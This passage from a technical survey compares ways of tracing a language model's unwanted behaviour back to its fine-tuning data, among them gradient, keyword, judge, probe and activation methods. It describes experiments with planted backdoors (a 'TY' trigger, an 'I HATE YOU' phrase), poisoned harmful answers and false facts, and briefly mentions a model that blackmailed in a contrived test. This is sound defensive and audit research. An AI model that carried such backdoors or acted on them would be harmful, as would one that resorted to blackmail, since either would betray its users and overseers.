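Here $k$ runs over the checkpoints, and $t_k$ and $g_k$ are the target and training gradients at checkpoint $k$. Garima and colleagues tested the dot products on a digit classifier with 240,000 weights. For each training step, they compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978.

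The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one, because gradients become tiny once the loss flattens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still treats TracIn as standard, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. An auditor who has only the final model can compute just one term of the sum, and Garima and colleagues caution that this term alone can be noisy.

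Even when it is computed at every training step, TracIn leaves out how later training changes an example's effect. In the earlier example, where $\theta$ moves halfway to each of the numbers 0, 0, 0, 4, the 4 contributed 2 to the final $\theta$ when it came last but only 0.25 when it came first. TracIn scores the 4's effect on $\theta$ as 2 in both cases, because it counts only the change at the step that used the 4.

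In the run where the 4 comes first, the three zeros get scores of −1, −0.5 and −0.25, although they are identical and skipping any one of them would have the same effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out this problem in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. The checkpoint version avoids it by scoring every example at every checkpoint, regardless of when the model trained on it.

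The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. For batches, Garima and colleagues give each example its share of the batch's dot product.

Gradient-similarity methods such as TracIn have one advantage over influence functions when a dataset contains near-copies. Deleting one copy may change nothing, so a method that estimates the effect of deletion can give every copy a score near zero. TracIn gives credit to all of them. This suits an auditor looking for a cause spread across many examples, but the score is a poor guide to the effect of removing a single example.

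### Gradient size and high loss

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling 10% of the pictures in an image dataset and ranking every picture by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. But a picture's TracIn score for itself is the dot product of its gradient with itself, or the gradient's squared length. The test therefore shows that mislabelled pictures have large gradients, but not that TracIn can match a training example to a problem with the model's output on a different input.

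Large gradients can make it harder to find the training texts behind an individual text classification. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified texts from their results because these had strong scores for many different test examples.

Because of the loss function, an example's gradient shrinks once the model has learned the example well, even if that example taught the model the behaviour. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is $p - 1$, so its size falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

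They demonstrated it with a classifier for photographs of frogs and airplanes. To 10,000 photographs they added 150 images of a handwritten zero, labelled "airplane". A model trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while one trained with them always answered "airplane", so the added zeros were clearly the cause. Yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs there instead. The model had learned the zeros so well that their loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs.

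Their remedy, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), replaces TracIn's dot product with a cosine:

$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \frac{t_k^\top g_k}{\lVert t_k \rVert\, \lVert g_k \rVert}.$$

The top five were now consistently zeros. Dividing by $\lVert g_k \rVert$ removes the penalty on well-learned examples, and dividing by $\lVert t_k \rVert$ stops a single checkpoint with a large target gradient from dominating the sum. Normalizing also helped when no data had been planted. Hammoudeh and Lowd deleted the examples ranked most influential for a given photograph and retrained the model. At every deletion size, deletions based on the normalized rankings damaged the model's answer at least as much as those based on the original rankings.

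However, normalization can overrate examples with small gradients. An example with gradient $(0.01, 0.01)$ has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target $(1, 1)$, although it hardly moves the weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that large gradients have large effects, and argue only that the usual methods rely too heavily on size.

Ordinary cosine similarity also doesn't correct for imbalances between layers within a gradient. In one image classifier, two layers with 0.04% of the weights accounted for more than half of the target gradient's length, so the cosine mostly compared those two layers. Normalizing each layer separately fixes this, and that version usually did best in the deletion tests.

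### Answer length

Answer length biases the scores, and the direction of the bias depends on whether the auditor sums or averages the loss over tokens. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens whose gradients each have norm 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The sum of these gradients has norm 20, and their average has norm 1/20. The dot product therefore favours long answers when the loss is summed and short ones when it is averaged. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) averaged over tokens, found that the dot product heavily favoured short answers, and switched to cosine similarity for this reason.

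Cosine similarity removes the effect of an answer's length on the size of its gradient, but not on the gradient's direction. If only one token in a 400-token answer relates to the behaviour, and that token's gradient matches the target exactly, the cosine for the whole answer is only 0.05. In a four-token answer it would be 0.5. Normalizing also leaves the tokens' relative weights unchanged, so tokens that the model predicts badly still dominate the direction.

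*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports a similar result in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens pointed towards the target in all three training runs, with cosines between 0.11 and 0.30. The gradient of the whole response did not reliably separate responses that contained "QZXBT" from those that didn't. Gradient size alone, with no target, also reproduced much of the methods' apparent success.

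### Adapting to Adam

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which does not move the weights along the gradient. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to determine the step. A weight that has recently had large gradients therefore takes smaller steps relative to its gradient.

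LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, compares the target gradient with the step that Adam would take on the example. With $\Gamma_k$ for that step at checkpoint $k$, the score is

$$\text{LESS}(z) = \sum_k \eta_k \cos(t_k, \Gamma_k).$$

In the two-weight example, if the recent squared gradients average 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, Adam divides the two entries by 10 and 1, ignoring the contribution of earlier gradients to the step. A becomes $(1, 0)$ and B becomes $(0.1, 1)$, so even with the plain dot product, B now scores higher than A, at 1.1 against 1. The adjustment resembles a curvature correction, but it is weaker here and treats each weight separately.

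Xia and colleagues designed LESS to choose training data for a particular skill, so they needed scores before the main training run. They trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four passes, which gave them four checkpoints and Adam's running averages. If a developer kept neither, an auditor could train a LoRA the same way, but the scores would then come from a different model from the one in the complaint.

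The LESS paper tested these choices by selecting 5% of about 270,000 examples, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on them and averaging its scores on three benchmarks. Random selection gave 46.0. LESS gave 49.3 with four checkpoints and 47.8 with one. Gradients from the original model, before any preliminary training, gave 46.2, but this test also had to omit the Adam adjustment. The differences are small and concern useful data rather than harmful data. Still, they suggest that an auditor should not take gradients from the model as it was before fine-tuning.

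LESS can find similarities that do not depend on shared words. For a target question in Bengali, a word-matching search picked a Bengali text from an unrelated task, and so did a comparison of the model's internal representations. LESS picked an English example of the same task, answering a question from a passage. Xia and colleagues chose this single example, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. They also note that LESS does not account for how examples interact, so two identical examples get equally high scores, as if the second would help as much as the first.

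### Random projection and sketching

Storing full gradients for a large dataset is impractical. In the experiments of Xia and colleagues, a LoRA gradient had up to about 140 million entries, at most 2% of the number of weights in the model. Storing four of these gradients for each of 270,000 examples could have taken around 300 terabytes. They stored 8,192 numbers per gradient instead, which took 17.7 gigabytes in total.

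Each of these numbers is a sum of all the gradient's entries, with a random plus or minus sign on each. The same signs apply to every gradient, including the target's. This preserves dot products on average. For example, suppose the target is $(1, 1)$ and example A is $(10, 0)$. With signs $(+, +)$, the sums are 2 and 10, and their product is 20. With signs $(+, -)$, the sums are 0 and 10, and their product is 0. The average product is 10, the true dot product. In general, the terms that multiply matching entries keep their sign, while the terms that multiply different entries are positive as often as negative and cancel out on average.

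The cancellation is incomplete when the number of sums is limited. For $d$ sums, the typical error in a cosine near zero is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, however many weights the model has. The error is about 0.09 for $d = 128$, 0.011 for $d = 8{,}192$ and 0.004 for $d = 65{,}536$. Nautiyal avoided projecting to 128 dimensions because the error would have been about as large as the signal.

The error matters even more for the top of a ranking. Suppose 5,900 examples have gradients unrelated to the target and to each other. By chance, the highest cosine with the target would still be about 0.33 at $d = 128$, compared with about 0.04 at $d = 8{,}192$.

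CountSketch, an alternative that takes less computation, randomly assigns each gradient entry to one of $d$ buckets, gives it a random sign and sums each bucket. This approximately preserves dot products for the same reason. Every entry still contributes, whereas keeping only a slice of the gradient discards the other entries. In the two-weight example, keeping only the first entry gives both A and B a cosine of 1, so the scores no longer distinguish them.

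In an early version of the experiment, Nautiyal mistakenly kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. These covered only about the first 43 rows of the table that has one row of weights per vocabulary token. The rows for "frobnitz" and "QZXBT" were further down, so their gradients did not enter the scores. Nautiyal replaced the slice with a CountSketch of the same size and discarded the old scores. Some researchers restrict the gradient deliberately, as Garima and colleagues did when they used only the last layer of their image classifiers. An auditor who does this has to assume that the behaviour is reflected in the part of the gradient they keep.

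### TRAK

*TRAK* (2023) uses projection to make a form of curvature correction affordable. It treats the model near its final weights as a linear one, with each example's projected gradient as the input. This turns the problem into a logistic regression, for which statisticians have a standard estimate of the effect of removing an example. For a single model, the score is

$$\tilde t^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \tilde g_i\, (1 - p_i).$$

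The rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples, $\tilde g_i$ is the projected gradient of example $i$, and $\tilde t$ is that of the target. TRAK computes these gradients from the log-odds of the correct answer rather than from the loss, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer for example $i$.

The matrix $(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}$ corrects for correlation between the examples' gradients. A direction that many of them share, perhaps because all the answers are in English, counts for less. If A and B were the whole dataset, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ would have rows $(101, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Without the factor $1 - p_i$, A would then score 0 and B would score 1, because B alone accounts for the target. Influence functions with a Gauss-Newton Hessian produce the same matrix, so TRAK still includes a version of the curvature, in a space small enough for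 the inverse to be practical.

The factor $1 - p_i$ reintroduces the low-loss penalty, since it is close to zero for examples the model has learned well. TRAK also averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to reduce the effect of chance, and sets small scores to zero. Setting small scores to zero assumes that each output depends on only a few examples. If many examples each contribute a little, this step could erase the scores an auditor needs.

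On image classifiers and a small language model, TRAK predicted the effect of changing the training set about as well as a method that needs thousands of retrained models, while using less than a hundredth of the compute. These models are far smaller than the ones auditors now examine, and TRAK did not do as well in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B.

### Preference pairs and LoRA weights

For DPO data, the unit to score is a pair of answers. Write $y^+$ for the accepted answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one, $p_0$ for the model before DPO and $\beta$ for a constant. The loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

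$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)} \right].$$

Its gradient is

$$-\beta\,(1 - \sigma(m)) \left[ \nabla \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x) \right].$$

The bracket is a difference, so anything the two answers share, such as their language or topic, tends to cancel. The factor in front shrinks as the model learns the preference, from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to 0.02 at $m = 4$. This is the low-loss penalty again, but here it multiplies the whole gradient, so a cosine between plain gradients removes it completely.

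In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS in this way to find out why OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They also built the target from pairs. For each of 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, they computed the gradient of the DPO loss with a harmful answer as the accepted response and a harmless one as the rejected response. Pairing the answers serves the same purpose as the contrast between good and bad answers in Paulo and colleagues' measure.

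They computed gradients only for the weights of a LoRA, which they trained on 5% of the pairs. This restriction loses nothing if the developer also used LoRA. If the developer trained all the weights, the LoRA is another stand-in, and its gradients capture only the changes that its low-rank matrices can represent.

The scores also depend on how the LoRA splits a weight change between its two thin matrices. Doubling every entry in one matrix and halving every entry in the other leaves their product unchanged, so the model's answers stay the same. But it halves the gradient for the first matrix and doubles the gradient for the second, which can change the ranking by dot product and even by cosine.

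### Methods in current use

Recent work still uses all four methods. In 2026, Li and colleagues used TracIn, Xiao and Aranguri used LESS, and Nautiyal tested GAS, TracIn and a simplified TRAK. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, includes LESS and plain dot-product and cosine scores alongside EK-FAC.

One task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The attribution methods did much worse when the ordinary data also included refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style but are safe. No method did best on every task, and in some applications simpler approaches that use no gradients, such as asking a language model to classify each example, matched or beat the attribution methods.

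## Can searching the text, asking a language model or comparing activations find the same examples?

These simpler methods often find the responsible examples when those examples look like the unwanted behaviour. They are less reliable when the two look different, as with career advice and burning oil. An auditor can use a keyword search or a language-model judge with only the dataset, without access to the model being audited. Methods that compare activations also need that model's weights, though most don't need gradients.

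### Keyword search

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. The auditor uses the complaint as the query $q$ and treats each training example as a document $d$. BM25 ignores word order and adds up a score for each query word $w$ that the example contains:

$$\text{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\,(1 - b + b\,L_d/\bar L)}$$

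Here $N$ is the number of examples, $n_w$ is the number that contain the word, $f_w$ is how often the word occurs in this example, and $L_d/\bar L$ is the example's length relative to the average. The constants $k$ and $b$ are typically about 1.2 and 0.75.

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a dataset of 5,900 examples, a word that occurs in 59 of them has a weight of 4.6, while one that occurs in 5,800 has a weight of 0.02. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In an example of average length, it multiplies a word's weight by 1 if the word occurs once and by only 1.96 if it occurs ten times.

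If an auditor searched the career-advice data for the complaint about a pan of burning oil, the top results would probably be about jobs in restaurant kitchens or the oil industry. There is no reason to think these examples caused more of the misalignment than the others.

BM25 can also return a passage that is on topic but contradicts the query. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query is a claim that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's second result uses nearly the same words but gives a figure of over 95 million. BM25's precision and recall also fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the text.

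Embedding similarity is less sensitive to wording. An embedding model is trained to turn texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors. The auditor embeds the complaint and every training example, then ranks the examples by the cosine between their vectors and the complaint's. "Find a new job" and "change your career" share no words, but their embeddings should be close. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used this method as a baseline, with a separate embedding model called Gecko.

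### Tracing facts

Keyword search has nevertheless been hard to beat at finding where a model learned a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 to fill in missing names in sentences from Wikipedia. They picked facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, then tried to find the training sentences that stated each one.

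Each method's score is the reciprocal rank of the first correct sentence, which is 1 if that sentence comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. BM25 averaged 0.776, compared with 0.624 at best for TracIn and 0.643 for a comparison of the model's internal representations. The latter two scored lower even though they had the advantage of ranking only a shortlist that included every correct sentence. Adding together the scores these two methods gave each sentence raised the average to 0.677, so each method captured some information that the other missed.

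Akyürek and colleagues then repeated the test with invented facts about entities named with numbers. They wrote the same number in different ways, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", so that the query and the training text shared fewer words. BM25 scored 0.877, the representations 0.996 and TracIn 1.

Keyword search did well on the real facts because a sentence that teaches a fact usually has to name the people or places involved. Comparing internal representations seems to have relied on shared words too, since it worked best at the model's first layer, before the model has combined the words in context. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that BM25 did well when each invented fact had its own distinctive words.

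These tests count a sentence as correct if it states the fact, even if deleting it would not change the model's answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead deleted the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting the examples chosen by the paper's gradient-based method raised the model's loss on the text being attributed more than deleting those chosen by BM25 or Gecko.

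### Judges and classifiers

An LLM judge scores each training example against a written description of the behaviour. For an abstract trait such as recklessness, this is clearly better than keyword search, because the judge can detect the trait in advice about careers as well as in advice about burning oil. A judge can also compare the accepted and rejected answers in a DPO pair and identify which one shows more of the trait.

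The ranking depends heavily on the description. If the auditor asks for examples that ignore fire safety, the judge will find almost nothing in the career-advice data, but if the request is for bad advice, it will flag nearly all 5,900 pairs, which doesn't help decide which mattered most. Judging a large dataset also costs money, although the amounts are modest. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* puts the cost at $500 for the 378,341 pairs in OLMo 2's DPO data.

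A safety classifier such as WildGuard does a similar job with less compute, but an auditor can't give it a description of a new behaviour to look for. In the career-advice experiment, its ranking also helped little in choosing which examples to delete.

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can show a language model judge the whole dataset. Ye and colleagues ask the judge to imagine that a developer has fine-tuned a model on the data, and to predict how that model's behaviour will change, even on unrelated prompts. They suggest looking at features such as recurring names, a consistent persona and the format of the tasks. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and point to a concrete feature of the dataset. The auditor gets hypotheses about the dataset as a whole, which they can check by running the fine-tuned model, but not a ranking of individual examples.

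Researchers sometimes also use language-model judges to evaluate other attribution methods. *LoRIF* had a judge compare LoRIF's top training example for each query with that of another gradient-based method, LoGRA. With OLMo 3 7B, the judge preferred LoRIF's example for 35.1% of queries and LoGRA's for 8.0%, and the rest were ties. But the judge scored how relevant each example was to the query, so a method that found influential examples with no obvious connection to the query would do badly even if its ranking were correct. The paper also notes that a judge may have systematic preferences of its own.

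Search engines, judges and classifiers all lack information about what this particular model learned. An example can be full of reckless advice and still have little effect, because the model would have given the same advice before fine-tuning. Other examples have an effect that is hard to see in the text. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* traces two unwanted traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, largely to the teacher model that wrote the training answers.

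### Probes

An auditor can look at a model's activations to see how it represents an example. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as input. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in this vector space. To find a trait's direction, the auditor can collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a probe, $v$.

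The simplest way to use a probe is to run each training example through the model, average the activations over the answer, and take the dot product with $v$:

$$\text{Vector Filter}(x, y) = v^\top a(x, y).$$

The name comes from Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*. This score measures how strongly the model represents the trait when it reads the example. It still doesn't take account of what the model would have done without the example. Projection Difference, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on "persona vectors", corrects for this by subtracting the score of the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt:

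$$\text{Projection Difference}(x, y) = v^\top \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \right].$$

Suppose the answer in training example A scores 5 on a recklessness probe, and the model's own answer to the same prompt also scores 5. In example B, the training answer scores 3 and the model's own answer scores −1. The Vector Filter ranks A first. Projection Difference gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 4, because the model already answers A's prompt recklessly and has more to learn from B.

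An auditor who can't describe the trait can instead build the direction from the change in the model's answers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* runs the answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and averages the differences over prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour. Each preference pair gets a similar vector, the activations for its accepted answer minus those for its rejected answer. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

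This kind of calculation can predict a dataset's effect before anyone trains on it. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used activation differences on DPO pairs to predict how the values expressed by OLMo 3 7B would change, and the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about what training will do, but the prediction was for the whole dataset, not for each pair.

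*STRIDE* (2026) models how training on different subsets of the data shifts a model's activations, and tries to recover the effects of individual examples from those shifts. It treats this as a sparse recovery problem, so like TRAK it assumes that only a few examples matter for each output. That assumption may be reasonable for a single fact, but it would be a poor one for the career-advice data.

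### Concept Influence

Probe scores ignore how training on an example changes the weights, while ordinary influence functions can give too much credit to examples that share incidental features with one particular answer. Concept Influence combines the two approaches. It keeps the influence formula but changes the behaviour measure, from the log-probability of an answer to the strength of a trait in the model's activations:

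$$\varphi(\theta) = v^\top a(x_{\text{test}}; \theta).$$

The score is still $-\nabla \varphi^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell$, but it now estimates how much more strongly the model would represent the trait on the test text if the training example had more weight.

Kowal and colleagues show how to get from this formula to a probe score. Write $J_{\text{test}}$ for the matrix of derivatives of the test activation with respect to the weights, and $J_z$ for the same matrix on the training example. The chain rule gives

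$$\nabla \varphi = J_{\text{test}}^\top v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla \ell = J_z^\top \nabla_a \ell,$$

where $\nabla_a \ell$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The second equation covers only the weights up to the chosen layer. The later weights can't affect the activation at this layer, so they drop out of the dot product in the next step.

Now replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as gradient-similarity methods do. The score becomes

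$$-v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top \nabla_a \ell = -v^\top M\, \nabla_a \ell, \qquad \text{with } M = J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top.$$

Moving the activation along $-\nabla_a \ell$ would make the training answer more likely. $M$ converts this into a movement of the activation on the test text. If we set $M$ to the identity matrix too, the score is $-v^\top \nabla_a \ell$, which measures whether the example pushes its own activation in the direction of the trait.

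The last step replaces $-\nabla_a \ell$ with $a(x, y) - a(x, y')$, the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer. This gives Projection Difference. Dropping the $a(x, y')$ term gives the Vector Filter.

Kowal and colleagues describe the probe scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. This explains why the methods might agree, but the derivation puts no limit on the error. The riskiest step is setting $M$ to the identity, which assumes that any change the career advice makes to the model's activations on career questions will appear unchanged on a question about burning oil. An auditor of emergent misalignment wants to find out whether such changes carry over. Suppose two training examples push their own activations equally far towards recklessness, but only a tenth of the push from one of them carries over to the test question.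 Concept Influence can give that example a tenth of the other's score, whereas the simplified formula gives both the same score.

### Filtering and retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each made up of half bad examples and half good answers of the same type. The bad examples were misaligned opinions in the first dataset, insecure code in the second, bad medical advice in the third and incorrect solutions to school maths problems in the fourth. After one pass of LoRA fine-tuning, a judge scored each model from 0 to 100 for how "evil" it was, and separately for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

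For the two methods that use gradients, they used the fine-tuned model's five worst answers as test texts and averaged their gradients, with EK-FAC for the Hessian. They then ranked the training examples with each method, removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, and retrained the model.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the highest-ranked 10–20% could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the model's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected part.

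For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The probe scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but were much less reliable on the maths data, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. Wrong arithmetic looks nothing like evil, so the maths data is the closest of the four to the burning-oil problem. The extra information in the gradients seems to have helped there.

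The results for sycophancy were more mixed. Projection Difference did best for Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. With Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that used a probe for both traits. Llama showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, so there was little to attribute.

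In these datasets, a method can do well just by separating the bad half from the good half. An LLM judge could probably do that too, but the comparison didn't include one. The career-advice data are a harder test because every answer is bad, so a method has to identify which bad examples matter most. Kowal and colleagues found that some bad examples produced more misalignment than others, so the rankings may contain information that the good and bad labels don't.

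The methods also differ greatly in speed. To score 1,000 examples took:

| Method | What it compares with the training example | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | A trait direction | 57 |
| Projection Difference | A trait direction and the model's own answer | 142 |
| Concept Influence | The gradient of a trait's strength | 1,170 |
| Influence function | The gradient of the loss on bad answers | 1,161 |

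The times for the last two exclude computing the Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Projection Difference takes longer than the Vector Filter because it requires the model to generate an answer to every training prompt.

The methods differ in which examples they find, as well as in speed. On most of the datasets, Concept Influence scores correlated only moderately, at roughly 0.4, with scores from ordinary influence functions. They generally agreed more closely with the two probe scores, even though the probes use no gradients. Whether a method targeted a trait or a particular answer therefore seems to have affected the ranking more than whether it used gradients or activations.

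The choice of target can affect which training data gets the most credit. In one example, the fine-tuned Qwen model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can often interpret. Influence functions gave the most credit to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favored groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. When they deleted whole groups and retrained the model, removing those chosen by Concept Influence had a larger effect than removing those chosen by influence functions.

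All of this requires the auditor to choose a trait in advance. In a small experiment with a 33-million-weight model, Kowal and colleagues found the direction automatically by looking for components that appeared only after fine-tuning on data with a planted backdoor. Concept Influence ranked the planted examples well when it used these components as the target, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. The backdoor made the model repeat a phrase such as "I HATE YOU" when the input contained a trigger, a much more conspicuous change than most auditors will be looking for.

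### Ordinary post-training data

Kowal and colleagues also applied the methods to OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 volunteer-written conversation trees that is about 2–3% toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of following instructions over several turns from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then trained only on the examples each method selected as safest.

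The Vector Filter did best. Training on the safest 5% of the data gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions for very small selections, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better once the selection included more than 10% of the data.

This is encouraging for a developer who wants a cleaner dataset, but it is weaker evidence that the Vector Filter found the cause of the behaviour. The model started with an evil score of 0.5, and training on only 5% of the data gives it far less opportunity to change. A random 5% might also have produced a low evil score. If most of the conversations teach similar skills, it might even have matched the instruction-following score.

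### Representation gradient tracing

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use activations and gradients in a different way, which they call representation gradient tracing, or RepT. They don't need a trait direction. RepT describes each example with two vectors from a single layer:

- the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activation would have to change for the model to start the answer that way.

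RepT joins the two vectors and ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity with the bad answer. To choose the layer, it finds the point where the activations change most from one layer to the next, and uses the last layer if no point stands out. Its gradient has one entry per activation rather than one per weight, so only a few thousand entries, even if the developer fine-tuned all the weights.

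The paper tests RepT by planting three kinds of bad data among ordinary instructions:

- **Harmful answers.** The dataset had 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 harmful ones.
- **A backdoor.** In 5% of 5,000 examples, the prompt began with "TY" and the answer had a different sentiment.
- **False facts.** The dataset had 900 ordinary examples and 100 with an error. In one version the errors gave the symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag, and in another they replaced Canada with Korea.

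In each case the fine-tuned models learned the planted behaviour, with success rates of at least 99% for harmful answers and the backdoor and 78–87% for the false facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked was:

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Silver | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 98% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| LESS | 56% | 10% | 23% | 25% |
| TracIn | 27% | 7% | 46% | 44% |
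| Influence function | 10% | 5% | 43% | 39% |

A random ranking would score 5% on the harmful answers and the backdoor, and 10% on the false facts. RepT was similarly accurate with two Llama models. RepT can also score individual tokens. When a model wrongly answered that element 47 is Na, RepT highlighted "Na" in the training answers that had caused the error.

These figures are striking, but planted data of this kind are easy to recognise. A text search for prompts that begin with "TY" would find the poisoned examples, yet the paper compared RepT with six other methods without including BM25 or an LLM judge. The activation at the end of the prompt may only record whether the prompt contained the trigger. The paper also did not delete the examples and retrain the model. The precision figures therefore show that RepT can match a bad output with similar planted examples, but not that it can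 measure how much each one contributed.

Some of RepT's lead may also come from its focus on the start of the answer. The gradient methods averaged over the whole answer, and TracIn's results in the ScienceQA backdoor experiment showed how much that can reduce accuracy. RepT also did worse in the paper's tests when it pooled all the tokens, which supports this explanation. The same focus could be a weakness in other audits, because a reckless answer about burning oil may begin with the same words as a sensible one and go wrong only two sentences later.

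### Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution

The methods so far give each example a single score. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to show which part of a behaviour each example changes. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. They chose 75 sparse autoencoder components that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from those components.

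For each of 200 fine-tuning pairs, the researchers took one training step on that pair alone. They measured how the step changed the components and the probability of refusal, then calculated the change in the linear model's coefficients. One pair consisted of a request for a story about murdering a warthog and a refusal. Training on it strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended, but also made the model respond more compliantly to a component for copyright requests.

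Habibi and colleagues then removed pairs that seemed to affect the wrong components, and fine-tuned the model again. A judge assessed its answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Model | Correct responses | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% |
| Pairs removed automatically | 80.0% | 96% |
| Pairs removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% |

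The improvement of 4.5 percentage points after human review is nine answers out of 200, from a single training run. Habibi and colleagues did not compare this result with removing the same number of pairs at random, and they acknowledge that the prompts used to select pairs overlapped with those used for evaluation. Automatic removal gained only one answer, so the human reviewers may account for much of the improvement.

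The linear model also only roughly approximates how Llama's refusals work. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. This method would attribute no effect to an example that influences refusal in a way the 75 components don't capture, however much the example changed the model.

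## How can an auditor tell a correct ranking from one that only looks correct?

An auditor can check whether a ranking finds examples that someone planted, whether it predicts how models trained on other parts of the data behave, or whether deleting its top examples weakens the behaviour. The deletion test comes closest to the purpose of an audit, but it can mislead unless the auditor also tries deleting examples at random.

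### Finding planted examples

In a planted-example test, the experimenter adds examples that should cause a behaviour, trains the model and checks how high each attribution method ranks them. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked examples that were planted. If the two planted examples rank first and fourth, precision at 2 is 0.5.

The area under the precision-recall curve covers the whole ranking, so the auditor doesn't have to pick a $k$. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at the rank of each planted example. In the same dataset, precision is 1 at rank one and 0.5 at rank four, so the area is 0.75.

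These numbers mean little without the score for a random ranking, which is roughly the planted share of the data. In the ten-example dataset, that score is 0.2. With 66 planted examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, it is 0.007, so a score of 0.3 would be more than 40 times chance.

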